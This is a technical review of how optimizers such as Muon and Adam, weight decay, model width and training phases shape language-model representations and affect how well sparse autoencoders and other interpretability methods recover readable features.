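Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, examined the weights first. They trained language models with 160 million parameters for 10,000 steps, using Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest:

| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss |
| --- | --- |
| None | 3.924 |
| Query and key matrices | 3.893 |
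| Value and output matrices of attention | 3.764 |
| Value and output matrices and feed-forward layers | 3.586 |
| All hidden matrices | 3.565 |

Using Muon only for the matrices that determine what a layer writes to the residual stream gave 94% of its full improvement over Adam. Across ten random seeds, these matrices had flatter spectra under Muon than under Adam by four measures, including effective rank. The paper shows the spectra only as curves. The models were trained for the same number of steps rather than to the same loss, so part of the difference could come from how far each had progressed.

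The query and key matrices were flatter under Muon too. In Han and colleagues' models, strong AdamW decay removed weak directions from the query-key product. If Muon's decay mainly caps the strongest directions, it may preserve more of the weak ones, but Wang and colleagues did not vary the decay.

They explain the link to rare facts with a simple model of memory. Each fact has a key uₖ, such as "the United Nations headquarters is located in", and a value vₖ, here "New York City". A matrix can store many facts as the sum of vₖuₖᵀ, and multiplying it by a key retrieves the value. At the start of training, the gradient is roughly this sum with each fact weighted by its frequency. If the keys are perpendicular to each other, and so are the values, the singular values are the frequencies. If one fact is ten times as common as another, their singular values have a ratio of 10 to 1, as in the earlier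 example. Muon learns both facts at the same rate, gradient descent learns the common one ten times faster, and Adam can do either, depending on the coordinates.

To test this in a real network, Wang and colleagues used an existing set of made-up biographies of more than 200,000 people and made some of them appear far more often in training than others. Models trained with Adam and Muon both answered almost perfectly when asked about people who appeared often. For people who appeared rarely, the model trained with Muon was much more accurate and learned faster. Again, using Muon only for the value, output and feed-forward matrices gave most of the benefit.

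However, the theory leaves out superposition. It assumes that keys are perpendicular, which requires at least as many dimensions as facts, so features don't need to share space. Wang and colleagues support this assumption with measurements on Llama 3 8B, where the keys and values of 3,000 facts were on average close to 90 degrees apart. But vectors in superposition would give the same result, because random directions in a large space are also nearly perpendicular on average.

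### More directions in the activations

Ruan and colleagues measured the activations themselves, in a language model with 124 million parameters and an image classifier, ViT-S, with 22 million. They tuned the learning rate and schedule separately for each optimizer, and averaged the results over all 12 layers:

| Measure | Language model, Adam | Language model, Muon | ViT-S, Adam | ViT-S, Muon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
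| Effective rank | 11.12 | 16.00 | 1.86 | 6.88 |
| Share of squared strength in the ten strongest directions | 86.3% | 82.7% | 96.4% | 89.0% |

These ranks look much smaller than those of Kulkarni and colleagues, partly because Ruan and colleagues square the singular values before computing the shares. For singular values of 9 and 1, the effective rank is 1.4 without squaring and 1.07 with it.

The paper's effective rank calculation, as described, doesn't subtract the average activation, which can matter a lot. Suppose an average vector holds 90% of the squared strength in a space of 384 dimensions and the other directions share the rest equally. The effective rank is then 2.5. If the average vector's share falls to 80%, the effective rank rises to 5.4, though the differences between inputs are as evenly spread as before. An SAE can subtract the average with its offset b_pre, so an increase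 in effective rank caused only by the average vector's smaller share wouldn't affect it.

Models trained with Muon also coped better, on average, with corrupted images and typing errors in text than those trained with Adam. Linear classifiers did at least as well on frozen image models trained with Muon as on those trained with Adam, in all eight combinations of model and dataset. After fine-tuning on three sets of instructions, the language models trained with Muon predicted the new text better. Ruan and colleagues conclude that training with Muon produces more robust and transferable features.

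### Larger models trained with Muon are easier to disturb

Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that whether Muon or AdamW does better after fine-tuning depends on how long pretraining lasted. They pretrained models with 30 to 600 million parameters on up to 154 billion tokens and fine-tuned them in about 29,000 runs. They measured how well each model learned the new task and how much worse it became at predicting its pretraining data. Muon always gave lower pretraining loss, but with enough pretraining data, AdamW gave the better combination of learning and forgetting.

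When the new task was a set of mathematical questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter in the 30-million-parameter model and at 10 in the 600-million-parameter model. These ratios correspond to about 9.6 billion and 6 billion tokens, which are similar amounts of text and far less than the trillions of tokens large models train on. The crossover ratio varied between tasks but fell with model size on all four.

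This doesn't directly contradict Ruan and colleagues, who reported only how well their language models learned the new text. A model can learn a new task well while forgetting more of what it knew.

Li and colleagues trace the reversal to how easily a disturbance changes the model's answer. They take the gap between the correct token's score and the average wrong score and divide it by the spread of the wrong scores. In their language models, this ratio was higher with Muon after little pretraining, but higher with AdamW after a lot. They also analysed a memory like the one Wang and colleagues studied, but with more facts than dimensions and equal frequencies. With enough facts per dimension, the ratio after one step was higher for gradient descent than for Muon, by a factor that approaches 3π/8 (about 1.18).

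One step of gradient descent makes the weight matrix roughly proportional to the sum of vₖuₖᵀ over the facts. The average correct score is the overlap between the weight matrix and that sum, so weights proportional to the sum maximize the score for a given overall size. Muon flattens the singular values, which moves the weights away from this optimum. With many more facts than dimensions, the average singular value of the sum is 8/(3π), or 85%, of the root mean square, and Muon's margin is lower by the same factor. When facts share directions, a weak singular direction no longer belongs to one rare fact, so strengthening it doesn't help any particular fact. One theory covers unequal frequencies without superposition and the other covers superposition with equal frequencies, but language models presumably have both unequal frequencies and superposition.

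Vlassis and colleagues saw a similar trend when they disturbed models by rounding. They took models at the same pretraining loss, rounded weights and activations to 4 bits, and averaged the accuracy on three tests:

| Parameters | AdamW | Muon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 million | 40.2% | 41.9% |
| 125 million | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| 350 million | 49.2% | 47.4% |
| 500 million | 55.2% | 50.6% |
| 760 million | 59.2% | 50.0% |
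| 1.5 billion | 62.5% | 47.8% |

Muon did worse despite having the smallest outliers. Vlassis and colleagues attribute this to how rounding errors accumulate from layer to layer. The larger models also had more layers and more training data, so size alone may not be responsible.

Other results favor Muon. In the 1.4-billion-parameter models of Park and colleagues, Muon alone gave a slightly better 4-bit score than Adam, 29.0 against 26.8, though both had fallen far from 41.5. Their Adam model had extreme outliers, which increase rounding error, while the AdamW models of Vlassis and colleagues lost little accuracy. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), a paper on model compression, Muon-optimized models lost less accuracy on six of eight tests. The kurtosis of their activations was lower on four tests, slightly higher on two and about the same on two. Muon probably doesn't make every model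 fragile, and the architecture seems to matter.

A model's fragility would affect its SAE scores, because replacing an activation with an SAE's reconstruction disturbs the model, and later layers can amplify the error. Two models could have SAEs with the same reconstruction error but different recovered cross-entropy because one model is less sensitive to errors.

### Networks that lose a solution they have learned

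Small networks sometimes memorise their training examples first and learn to solve new ones much later, which researchers call grokking. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) examines transformers that learned to add numbers modulo 113. They grokked faster with Muon for the hidden matrices and AdamW for the embeddings and the output than with AdamW alone. But in all nine configurations, accuracy on new examples later collapsed.

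Muon discards the size of the gradient, so its steps stay large even when there is almost nothing left to learn. Once the networks had solved the training set, the gradient fell to about a millionth, and the matrices trained with Muon moved 8 times faster per parameter than the rest. The hidden layers and the output then stopped matching each other. Freezing either group of weights prevented the failure.

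In some collapses, the components of the representation that solve the task still gave perfect answers on their own, while the full network scored 45.85% because other components outweighed them. A researcher could find all the right features in such a network and wrongly expect it to work.

Accuracy also fell below the threshold in four of five runs with AdamW, to as low as 27.59%. Removing Muon's normalisation and orthogonalisation didn't help either. The number of frequency components in effective use fell from 326 to 4, and the network never recovered. In language model pretraining, by contrast, the loss stays well above zero, and the learning rate usually falls towards the end, which shrinks Muon's steps. The experiment is therefore more relevant as a warning about training small networks long after they have solved their task than as evidence about pretraining.

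### Weak directions in very large models

Muon's equal treatment of directions depends on the Newton–Schulz approximation, which may get worse as models grow. Magakyan and colleagues tracked the singular values of the momentum matrices in models with 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters. After a short initial phase, the values settled at levels that were lower in models with more parameters. With N parameters, the levels scaled roughly as N^(−0.25) in most layers, but as steeply as N^(−0.96) in some late layers.

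If these trends continued from 2.8 billion to a trillion parameters, the singular values would fall by a factor of about 4 in most layers and about 280 in the worst late layers. Many directions in those late layers would then be too weak for five rounds of the iteration to bring their singular values close to 1. The polynomial is almost a straight line near zero, so Muon would act like gradient descent for these directions, with updates proportional to the gradient. Any advantage for rare features would shrink as a result.

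Prediction loss might not reveal the problem. Magakyan and colleagues found that updating only the strongest half of the directions reduced training efficiency only slightly, while updating only the strongest tenth reduced it by about 50%. A laboratory that tunes for loss could therefore neglect the weaker half. DeepSeek-V4's training used ten rounds, which should reach weaker directions. The extrapolation is also uncertain for MoE models, whose individual matrices are much smaller than their total parameter counts suggest. Researchers usually train SAEs on middle layers, so the late layers may matter less for SAEs.

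### What an SAE might find

There seems to be no published comparison of SAEs on matched models trained with Adam and Muon. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses Muon to train the autoencoder rather than the language model being analysed. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that SAE features align with outlier dimensions but give no data.

Better-represented rare features should help an SAE. Missing a feature adds to the reconstruction error in proportion to the feature's frequency times the average squared length of its part of the activation when it is present. If Muon makes a rare feature three times as strong, missing it adds nine times as much error, so the SAE is more likely to learn a latent for it. The same applies to unwanted features. In an experiment in *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), two features both predicted the label, and the choice of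 optimizer changed which one dominated the solution even though the training data were identical.

The drawback of Muon is that an autoencoder has more directions to explain. If it reproduced only the ten strongest, it would miss 13.7% of the squared strength in Ruan and colleagues' Adam-trained language model and 17.3% in the one trained with Muon. In ViT-S, the missing share would rise from 3.6% with Adam to 11.0% with Muon. At the same number of active latents, reconstruction error could therefore be higher with Muon even if the features were easier to recognise.

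We can't tell from the spectrum which effect is larger. If 768 perpendicular features are equally common and only one is active at a time, the spectrum is perfectly flat and an SAE needs one active latent per input. Random noise spread equally over 768 dimensions also has a flat spectrum, but an SAE can't reconstruct it with only a few active latents. Flatter activations help SAEs only if the additional directions contain sparse features.

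Park and colleagues have released the models needed for a direct test. Their Adam and Muon models are the same size, were trained on the same 100 billion tokens and, before quantization, had the same average test score and perplexity on Wikipedia text. One could train several SAEs on each model, after subtracting the mean activation and equalising the scale, and compare latents for rare concepts, reconstruction error and recovered cross-entropy. Repeating the comparison on the released variants without outliers would show how much of any difference comes from the outlier dimensions.

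## How representations change with model size

A wider model has more room for features, so their directions should interfere less as models grow, provided that width grows faster than the number of features active at once. Some of the largest models, however, have grown without getting wider. Researchers have directly compared few models of different sizes, and most of those have 12 billion parameters or fewer.

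### How many features fit into a given width

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out how wide a layer must be for linear probes to read every feature. In their setup, each feature i has a representation vector aᵢ, which the network adds to the activation, and a probe vector bᵢ, whose dot product with the activation should return the feature's value. For every input with at most k of the n features active, at strengths between −1 and 1, every readout must be within ε of the true value.

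For a given ε, they proved that a width proportional to

k² log n

is enough, and that no arrangement can manage with less than something proportional to

(k²/log k) · log(n/k)

Older results from compressed sensing show that a width proportional to k log(n/k) suffices with a nonlinear decoder. A linear readout therefore requires roughly k times that width.

The sufficient width comes from random vectors. If each feature uses the same vector for representation and probe, and no two vectors overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features can disturb a readout by at most ε. With the constants in the proof, a layer of width m has room for at least

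n = exp(mε²/(4k²))

features. Take a width of 7,168 and ε = 0.5, which is just enough to tell a feature of strength 1 from an absent one. With five features active at a time, the formula guarantees room for about 60 million, and doubling the width squares that number. With ten active at a time, it guarantees only 88, far fewer than the 7,168 features that could simply have perpendicular directions.

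The exponential capacity is therefore guaranteed only when very few features are active. But this guarantee covers even the worst possible input, and interference is typically much smaller.

The proof of the lower bound starts from the matrix of all dot products ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩. Its rank is at most m, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1. Noga Alon proved that such a matrix must have high rank if all its other entries are small. Garg and colleagues applied this result to every sufficiently large group of features and showed that each contains a pair that interferes noticeably. Counting these pairs shows that some probe responds to at least 2k other features. At least k of these responses have the same sign, so an input that activates those k features makes the readout wrong by more than ε. For features that are either present or absent, adding a bias and an activation function to the probe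 hardly changes the bound.

This argument limits the overlap between one feature's probe and another feature's representation, but two representation vectors can still overlap almost completely. Garg and colleagues construct an example by adding one long vector to every aᵢ and a different, nearly perpendicular one to every bᵢ. All the representation vectors then point in almost the same direction, yet the probes still work if the layer is somewhat wider. A higher average cosine similarity in one model than in another therefore doesn't prove that the first has less room for features.

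If all vectors must have a length close to 1 and the readout error is small, each probe has to line up with its own feature, and different features have to be nearly perpendicular. Weight decay keeps vectors short, so it might push a network towards this arrangement, although Garg and colleagues did not study training.

Width also limits a layer's ability to compute new features, such as "both A and B are present", from stored ones. Under the criteria in *The Ball and the Box* (2026), the number of features that a layer can handle grows exponentially with m/k. The constant in the exponent depends on details such as the layer's bias. For the "both A and B" task, setting the bias at the midpoint reduces the capacity from n to n^(1/4), for example from a million features to about 32. Two models of the same width could therefore have very different capacities for computation.

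### Growth in width, depth and experts

With random feature directions of length 1 in a model of width m, each active feature of strength 1 adds about 1/m to the expected squared interference, so k active features add about k/m, regardless of the total number of features. At a width of 7,168, going from 1 million to 2.4 million features raises the Welch bound only from 0.01177 to 0.01179. Increasing the number of active features by the same factor would raise typical interference by about half.

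The two models that DeepSeek describes show how little of a model's growth may go into width:

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model width | 4,096 | 7,168 | 1.75 |
| Layers | 43 | 61 | 1.42 |
| Routed experts per layer | 256 | 384 | 1.5 |
| Inner size of an expert | 2,048 | 3,072 | 1.5 |
| Total parameters | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion | 5.6 |

Nearly all the parameters are in the experts, so the upper four ratios multiply to about 5.6, the ratio of total parameters. Only the first of these ratios lowers the Welch bound.

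DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 671 billion, but both models have a width of 7,168. If DeepSeek had scaled width and depth in proportion, V4-Pro would have been about 34% wider and its average squared overlap a quarter lower. Because the width stayed the same, the argument that overlap falls with size implies no reduction here.

Adding experts could still give a model many more features, though it may add few to any single activation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 1.18 million routed neurons in each layer, or 165 for every dimension of the layer's input, compared with 128 in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each neuron can read one direction and write another. But only six routed experts process a given token, so at most 18,432 of the neurons in a DeepSeek-V4-Pro layer can write anything for that token.

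From DeepSeek-V3.2 to V4-Pro, active parameters rose from 37 to 49 billion, a much smaller increase than in total parameters. If the number of active features grew in proportion to active parameters, typical interference would rise by about 15%, which would be fairly harmless. But nobody has measured the number of active features in either model, and engineers could also use extra experts to activate more features per token.

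Routing also changes where interference happens. Two features that occur only in tokens sent to different experts can't interfere inside those experts, though their directions can still overlap in the residual stream. The toy autoencoders used for the weight decay results have no routing, so they can't show how training divides features among experts.

Width alone may overstate how crowded features are in DeepSeek-V4, which carries four parallel streams of 7,168 numbers each, or 28,672 in total, between layers. Each layer reads a weighted combination of the streams, which has 7,168 entries, and the weights depend on the token. A layer could give one stream a weight near zero and so avoid interference from features stored there.

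In a model with an ordinary residual stream, extra layers add places to compute features but no dimensions, since every layer writes to the same space. Shi and colleagues describe theoretical work on certain families of yes-or-no tasks for which a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute the answers than to store them. A model could therefore be wide enough to store its features but too narrow to compute with them.

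### Distances and predictions

*Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, 2026) compares the distances between activations in trained networks with the directions that the unembedding matrix reads. Its measure, Subspace PGA, tests whether the distances in a layer align better with this readout subspace than with random subspaces of the same size. The result is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the alignment exceeds the average for random subspaces.

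Xu examined seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and three models from other families. In all of them, intermediate layers were clearly organised for prediction, with peak scores between 9 and 24. In models with a width of 1,024 or less, the late layers gradually lost this organisation during training, while the loss kept improving. Models with a width of 2,048 or more kept it throughout. Among the Pythia models, the boundary lies between 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

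Xu traces the loss of alignment to a few dominant directions that move away from the readout. Suppose two activations differ by 1 within the readout subspace and by 5 along a dominant direction outside it. The squared distance between them is 26, and the readout difference accounts for only about 4% of it. Removing the dominant direction leaves only the difference that matters for prediction. Xu found that removing such directions restored the alignment in the small models, so the organisation was still present but masked by these directions.

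This is some of the best evidence that larger models could be easier to analyse. Dominant directions can take up an SAE's capacity, so having fewer of them in the late layers would leave more capacity for other features. But Xu trained no SAEs for this comparison, and a z-score against random subspaces doesn't show whether individual features are separable. The Pythia models also vary in depth as well as width, and their peak learning rate falls from 0.001 in the smallest model to 0.00012 in the largest.

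In November 2026, Xu replaced the May preprint with a different paper, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, which gives a reason for caution about distances in general. In ten models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, Xu took the final vector's component along the weakest 5% of the unembedding matrix's singular directions and replaced that component with its average. Compared with random changes of the same length, this moved the token scores less but, on average, changed the predicted probabilities several times as much.

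Predictions depend mostly on differences between a few plausible tokens. After "She poured the milk into the", a model might give "cup" and "glass" a probability of one half each. Raising one token's score by a small amount δ and lowering the other's by δ changes the prediction by about δ²/2 in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The same change to the scores of two implausible tokens has almost no effect. The vocabulary as a whole can vary very little along the directions that separate "cup" from "glass", which is why those directions have small singular values.

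Most of the excess rise in the loss also came from a tenth of the documents. An SAE could therefore have a low reconstruction error and still blur the choice between the two best tokens in some contexts. Xu tested only the final vector, so the result may not hold in the middle layers, but it is a good reason not to compare models by reconstruction error alone.

The effect of size may also depend on the subject of the text. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) compares models as they reason about different topics. When the number of parameters increased ninefold, to 70 billion, the geometry of legal reasoning changed markedly. For difficult science questions, the measured number of dimensions barely changed, from 237 to 235. An average over all topics could hide such a difference.

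### Three phases of pretraining

A model's geometry also changes during training, and not always in one direction. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), Li, Agrawal and colleagues followed Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion. At many checkpoints, they fed the models 15,000 texts and recorded the final layer's activation at the last token of each text. They then computed the effective rank from the share of the variance along each principal direction.

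The models went through three phases. At first, the activations collapsed onto a few dominant directions. Then they spread out, and the effective rank rose two- to threefold. Finally, the variance became concentrated again as the strongest directions remained and others shrank. The same sequence appeared in the middle layers and in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues report that the collapse coincided with the learning-rate warmup, the short period at the start of training when engineers raise the learning rate to its peak. Testing whether the warmup causes the collapse would require varying the warmup. A simple linear classifier trained by gradient descent also went through all three phases when some classes were much more common than others and there were fewer dimensions than classes. Both conditions hold for language models and their vocabularies,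 so the learning-rate schedule may not be the main cause.

During the phase when the activations spread out, the models' predictions came to resemble those of a simple lookup table of short word sequences from the training data. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, improved mostly during the final phase, when the activations became concentrated. These are also correlations, but they suggest that a lower effective rank late in training isn't necessarily a sign of damage.

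The phases seriously complicate comparisons across model sizes. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and its representations seemed to expand and contract again late in training. Two models of different sizes could therefore differ in effective rank just because one was further through the phases. After pretraining, fine-tuning on examples or human preferences tended to spread the activations out, while reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers concentrated them. A fair comparison should use models at similar stages, ideally with several checkpoints for each.

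### Why larger models need larger dictionaries

In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active latents held fixed, larger language models needed SAEs with more total latents to reach the same reconstruction error. Possible explanations include that larger models have more features, that they activate more features per token, or that the extra latents describe the same features in finer detail.

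*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studies the possibility that larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) capture finer detail. In the simplest version of its theory, every feature is either on or off, features don't overlap, and each needs one latent. An SAE with N latents then learns the N most frequent features. If the frequency of the feature with rank i is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), the error from the features the SAE misses falls as 1/N^α. For α = 0.5, halving this error takes four times as many latents.

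Some features vary continuously along a curve or surface, which researchers call a feature manifold. For points on a circle, an SAE can keep lowering its loss by adding latents that each cover a shorter arc. Suppose the most common feature is such a manifold, and its error falls as 1/c^β when c latents cover it. One more latent there lowers the error by roughly 1/c^(1+β), while giving that latent to the next undiscovered feature, with rank i, lowers it by roughly 1/i^(1+α). The SAE does best when the two gains are equal, which means

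i ≈ c^((1+β)/(1+α))

leaving out constant factors. If β is smaller than α, the exponent is below 1, and most of the latents end up on the manifold. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real models, because nobody knows α or β for them. When the toy features varied in strength as well as in position on the manifold, extra latents soon stopped improving the SAEs, which is encouraging if real features resemble these. Still, the theory shows why the number of latents is a poor estimate of the number of features. A larger model that needs more latents might only be representing the same manifolds in finer detail.

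### Latents that are active on much of the text

SAEs are built on the assumption that features are rare, but some latents in trained SAEs activate on 10% to 50% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these dense latents are an artifact of SAE training. They took activations from a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents, and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing a subspace spanned by the same number of ordinary latents didn't have this effect.

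The dense latents reflect something in the model. They often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, because a latent can't be negative, so the SAE needs two to represent both directions along a line. Some track the position in a sentence or paragraph, and others promote words that begin with a particular letter. The late layers had more dense latents than the middle layers.

Another group lies in the weakest singular directions of the unembedding matrix, the ones in Xu's later experiment. Among latents with more than a fifth of their encoder's length in the last ten directions, 75% were dense. At least one pair helps the model regulate its confidence in its predictions: removing the pair made the output less uncertain, mostly through the last normalisation layer. Sun and colleagues say these directions have little direct effect on the next token, but Xu found a considerable direct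 effect even with the normalisation scale held fixed. The two experiments used different models and numbers of directions, so they don't strictly contradict each other. They suggest that researchers shouldn't discard latents in this region as noise.

Dense signals use up some of the latents that an SAE can activate for each token. If a TopK SAE allows 50 latents per token and ten dense directions are always present, only 40 remain for everything else. If larger models have more dense directions, a limit that suits a small model would leave a smaller share of latents for rare features in a larger one. Researchers have trained SAEs on much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, but Sun and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, so their findings don't show whether larger models have more dense directions.

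### What can mislead a comparison of SAEs

Using the same number of active latents for every model can produce a false trend. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs on artificial activations with 50 perpendicular features, about 11 of which were active at a time. With 11 active latents, the SAE learned every feature correctly. With 18, it mixed some features but still learned many correctly. With five, every latent combined several features that tended to occur together or to exclude each other.

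This mixing lowers the SAE's loss. With five active latents, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features would have had 4.88. A researcher who chose the SAE with the lower error would have rejected the correct one. Starting with too few active latents and raising the number later didn't fully correct the problem, but starting with too many and lowering the number did.

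If larger models activate more features per token, an SAE setting that works well on a small model could produce mixed latents on a large one. The features would then appear less clean in the larger model, even though only the setting had become less suitable. The result from Gao and colleagues has the same ambiguity because they kept the number of active latents fixed while the language model grew.

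Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the number of active latents that makes the SAE's decoder directions overlap least on average. In their toy models, this identified the true number, and in Gemma 2 2B it agreed with the number that gave the best sparse probing results. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too few active latents. The method works for choosing a setting within one model, but the overlap isn't comparable between models of different widths, because the average absolute cosine similarity of random directions falls from about 0.025 at a width of 1,024 to about 0.009 at 7,168.

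Dictionary size presents a similar choice, and every option can bias the comparison. If both SAEs have the same number of latents, the larger model's may miss more rare features. Making the dictionary proportional to width assumes that the number of features grows with width, which DeepSeek's unchanged width makes doubtful. Comparing SAEs at the same reconstruction error avoids assuming how the number of features scales, but the error can be low for the wrong reasons, as the toy experiment shows. It is safer to train SAEs with a range of dictionary sizes on each model and see whether the conclusion changes.

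Paulo and Belrose showed that the features an SAE learns also depend on its starting weights, so a comparison needs several SAEs per model. It also needs a baseline with almost no learning. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. If an SAE with nearly random directions would score about as well, a constant score from small to large models is weak evidence that readable features survive.

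Even perfect SAEs couldn't separate the effects of size and training recipe when the models differ in both. The learning rate and batch size usually change with model size, and Kulkarni and colleagues found that batch size influences the effective rank of the unembedding matrix. Public model families also tend to become wider and deeper together. To isolate width, one would have to train models of different widths, but with the same depth and number of experts, under one scaling rule and then repeat the series under another. If features became cleaner with width under both rules, the cause would probably be the added width rather than the scaling rule.

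## Whether tuning for loss favours readable features, and what training for them costs

Companies that explain their training settings usually say they chose them for loss, stability or speed. Readable features are at best a by-product, and there are plausible arguments that tuning for loss makes features either more or less readable. A few groups have trained models specifically to be readable, and their results give some idea of the trade-offs.

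### The case that tuning for loss works against readability

In the toy model of Liu and colleagues, networks of the same width reach a lower loss when they store more features in superposition. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging superposition in language models, so that smaller models can match larger ones. Their example is nGPT, a transformer design that keeps hidden states and the rows of weight matrices at length 1. They credit it with better performance and faster training, and compare it to the negative weight decay in their own experiments, which pulls every feature vector towards length 1. Unlike nGPT, HyperP fixes only the norm of a whole matrix, so a single row can still shrink to almost nothing. If Liu and colleagues are right, a laboratory that tunes for the lowest loss will tend to choose designs that store more features in superposition.

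For that to happen, the settings a laboratory tries must change the amount of superposition. Measurements on language models cast some doubt on this, because models trained with ordinary positive weight decay already store all their tokens, so there may be little left to gain. nGPT's advantage would also have to come from superposition, but fixed norms have other benefits that could explain it, such as keeping the size of each update steady relative to the weights. HyperP saved compute without fixing the norms of individual rows.

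More superposition would also have to make features harder to extract. This isn't certain either, since SAEs exist to handle superposition.

### The case that it helps

Several findings from earlier sections suggest that laboratories tuning for loss could also be improving representations without trying to. In small language models, stronger weight decay and larger batches raised the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, and the Muon optimiser helped with rare facts. Weight decay also made linear probes more accurate and grouped related words by meaning.

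A more general reason for optimism is that the concepts that help a model predict text may largely be the ones people find meaningful, as hisku points out in *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*. The same essay also gives the pessimistic view that superposition is an efficient form of compression, so preventing it should make a model less capable for its compute.

The optimistic case, in which tuning for loss also favours readable features, requires that the weight decay giving the lowest loss weakens dominant directions without removing useful ones. The benefits must also persist in wide models, where batch size mattered little in Kulkarni and colleagues' sweep. Finally, effective rank and probe accuracy must track what an SAE can separate, and nobody has tested whether they do.

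Both arguments could be right, because they concern different properties. Tuning could make a model store more features in the same space and also keep a few directions from dominating it.

### Transformers with almost all weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested a much stronger intervention in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained models on Python code and, after every AdamW step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. The share of nonzero weights fell gradually, usually over the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations. With so few nonzero weights, each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many of them.

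The interpretability measure used 20 simple tasks written for the study, such as deciding whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest part of the network that could reach a loss of 0.15 while every other component was frozen at its average activation. The score was the number of nonzero weights connecting the components in that part, averaged over the tasks.

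These circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense models with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections. Removing the circuits while keeping the rest of the network severely damaged performance on the tasks, which is good evidence that the models use the circuits.

However, the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability, partly because scattered nonzero weights don't form the dense blocks of numbers that the hardware processes fastest. An H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks but only about 60 trillion on other calculations. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones.

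Widening a model while keeping its number of nonzero weights fixed improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size, lowering both. But the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists this as a problem.

Longer training, however, lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. This is the most direct evidence of a conflict between loss and readability, but it comes from a very unusual kind of model. Having fewer nonzero weights also improved one measure of interpretability while generally worsening another. Circuits got smaller, but it was generally harder to replace each component's activation with one of just two values.

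In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether single weights have a describable role. They removed a weight, had a language model write a short program to identify the contexts where the removal mattered, and restored the weight only in those contexts. A weight counted as interpretable if, on new text, restoring it in those contexts reliably recovered at least 75% of its effect and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

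About 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model passed the interpretability test. In Drori's pair of models, 9.6% passed in the sparse version and 1.5% in the dense one. The sparse version has a dense output head, which recovers some of the performance lost to full sparsity. Because the sparse version keeps only about 2% of its weights, the dense version should contain roughly eight times as many interpretable weights in total, but they are mixed in with far more uninterpretable ones.

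### Penalties on superposition

Milder constraints are much cheaper, but they don't always work. In the essay *Training for Interpretability*, hisku trained a language model with 30 million parameters on children's stories and added several penalties or limits. The essay measures polysemanticity by how widely a neuron's activity spreads over different kinds of context:

| Constraint | Polysemanticity | Perplexity (19.8 without constraint) |
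| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty on correlation between neurons | + 15% | + 1.5 |
| Penalty on neurons active in many kinds of context | − 20% | + 0.5 |
| Penalty on the total size of activations | − 5% | + 3 |
| Only the top 10% of neurons stay active | − 30% | + 0.7 |

The correlation penalty reduced correlation between neurons by about 40%, but it made them less specific. The rotation example from the beginning of the report shows how this can happen. If the two features are independent and vary equally, the rotated neurons are uncorrelated, yet each responds to both features. Training can therefore satisfy the penalty without making any single neuron easier to read.

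Limiting the number of active neurons worked best, but about 35% of the neurons never activated. SAEs trained on this model needed fewer active latents and reconstructed its activations less accurately. A manual check of 20 neurons from each model found nine (45%) clearly monosemantic in this model and five (25%) in the unconstrained one, a difference that could easily be chance.

### The price of more readable neurons

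In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 five-layer models of width 256 on children's stories. Each feed-forward layer has M × 256 neurons, of which only the K most active may produce an output. Their main model uses M = 32 and K = 8, so at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at once. An ordinary model with M = 4, and so one-eighth as many neurons per layer, reached the same loss.

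In an automated description test like the one for SAE latents, 100 neurons from the sparse model scored 86.6% and 100 neurons from the ordinary model scored 60.5%. Guessing would score 50%.

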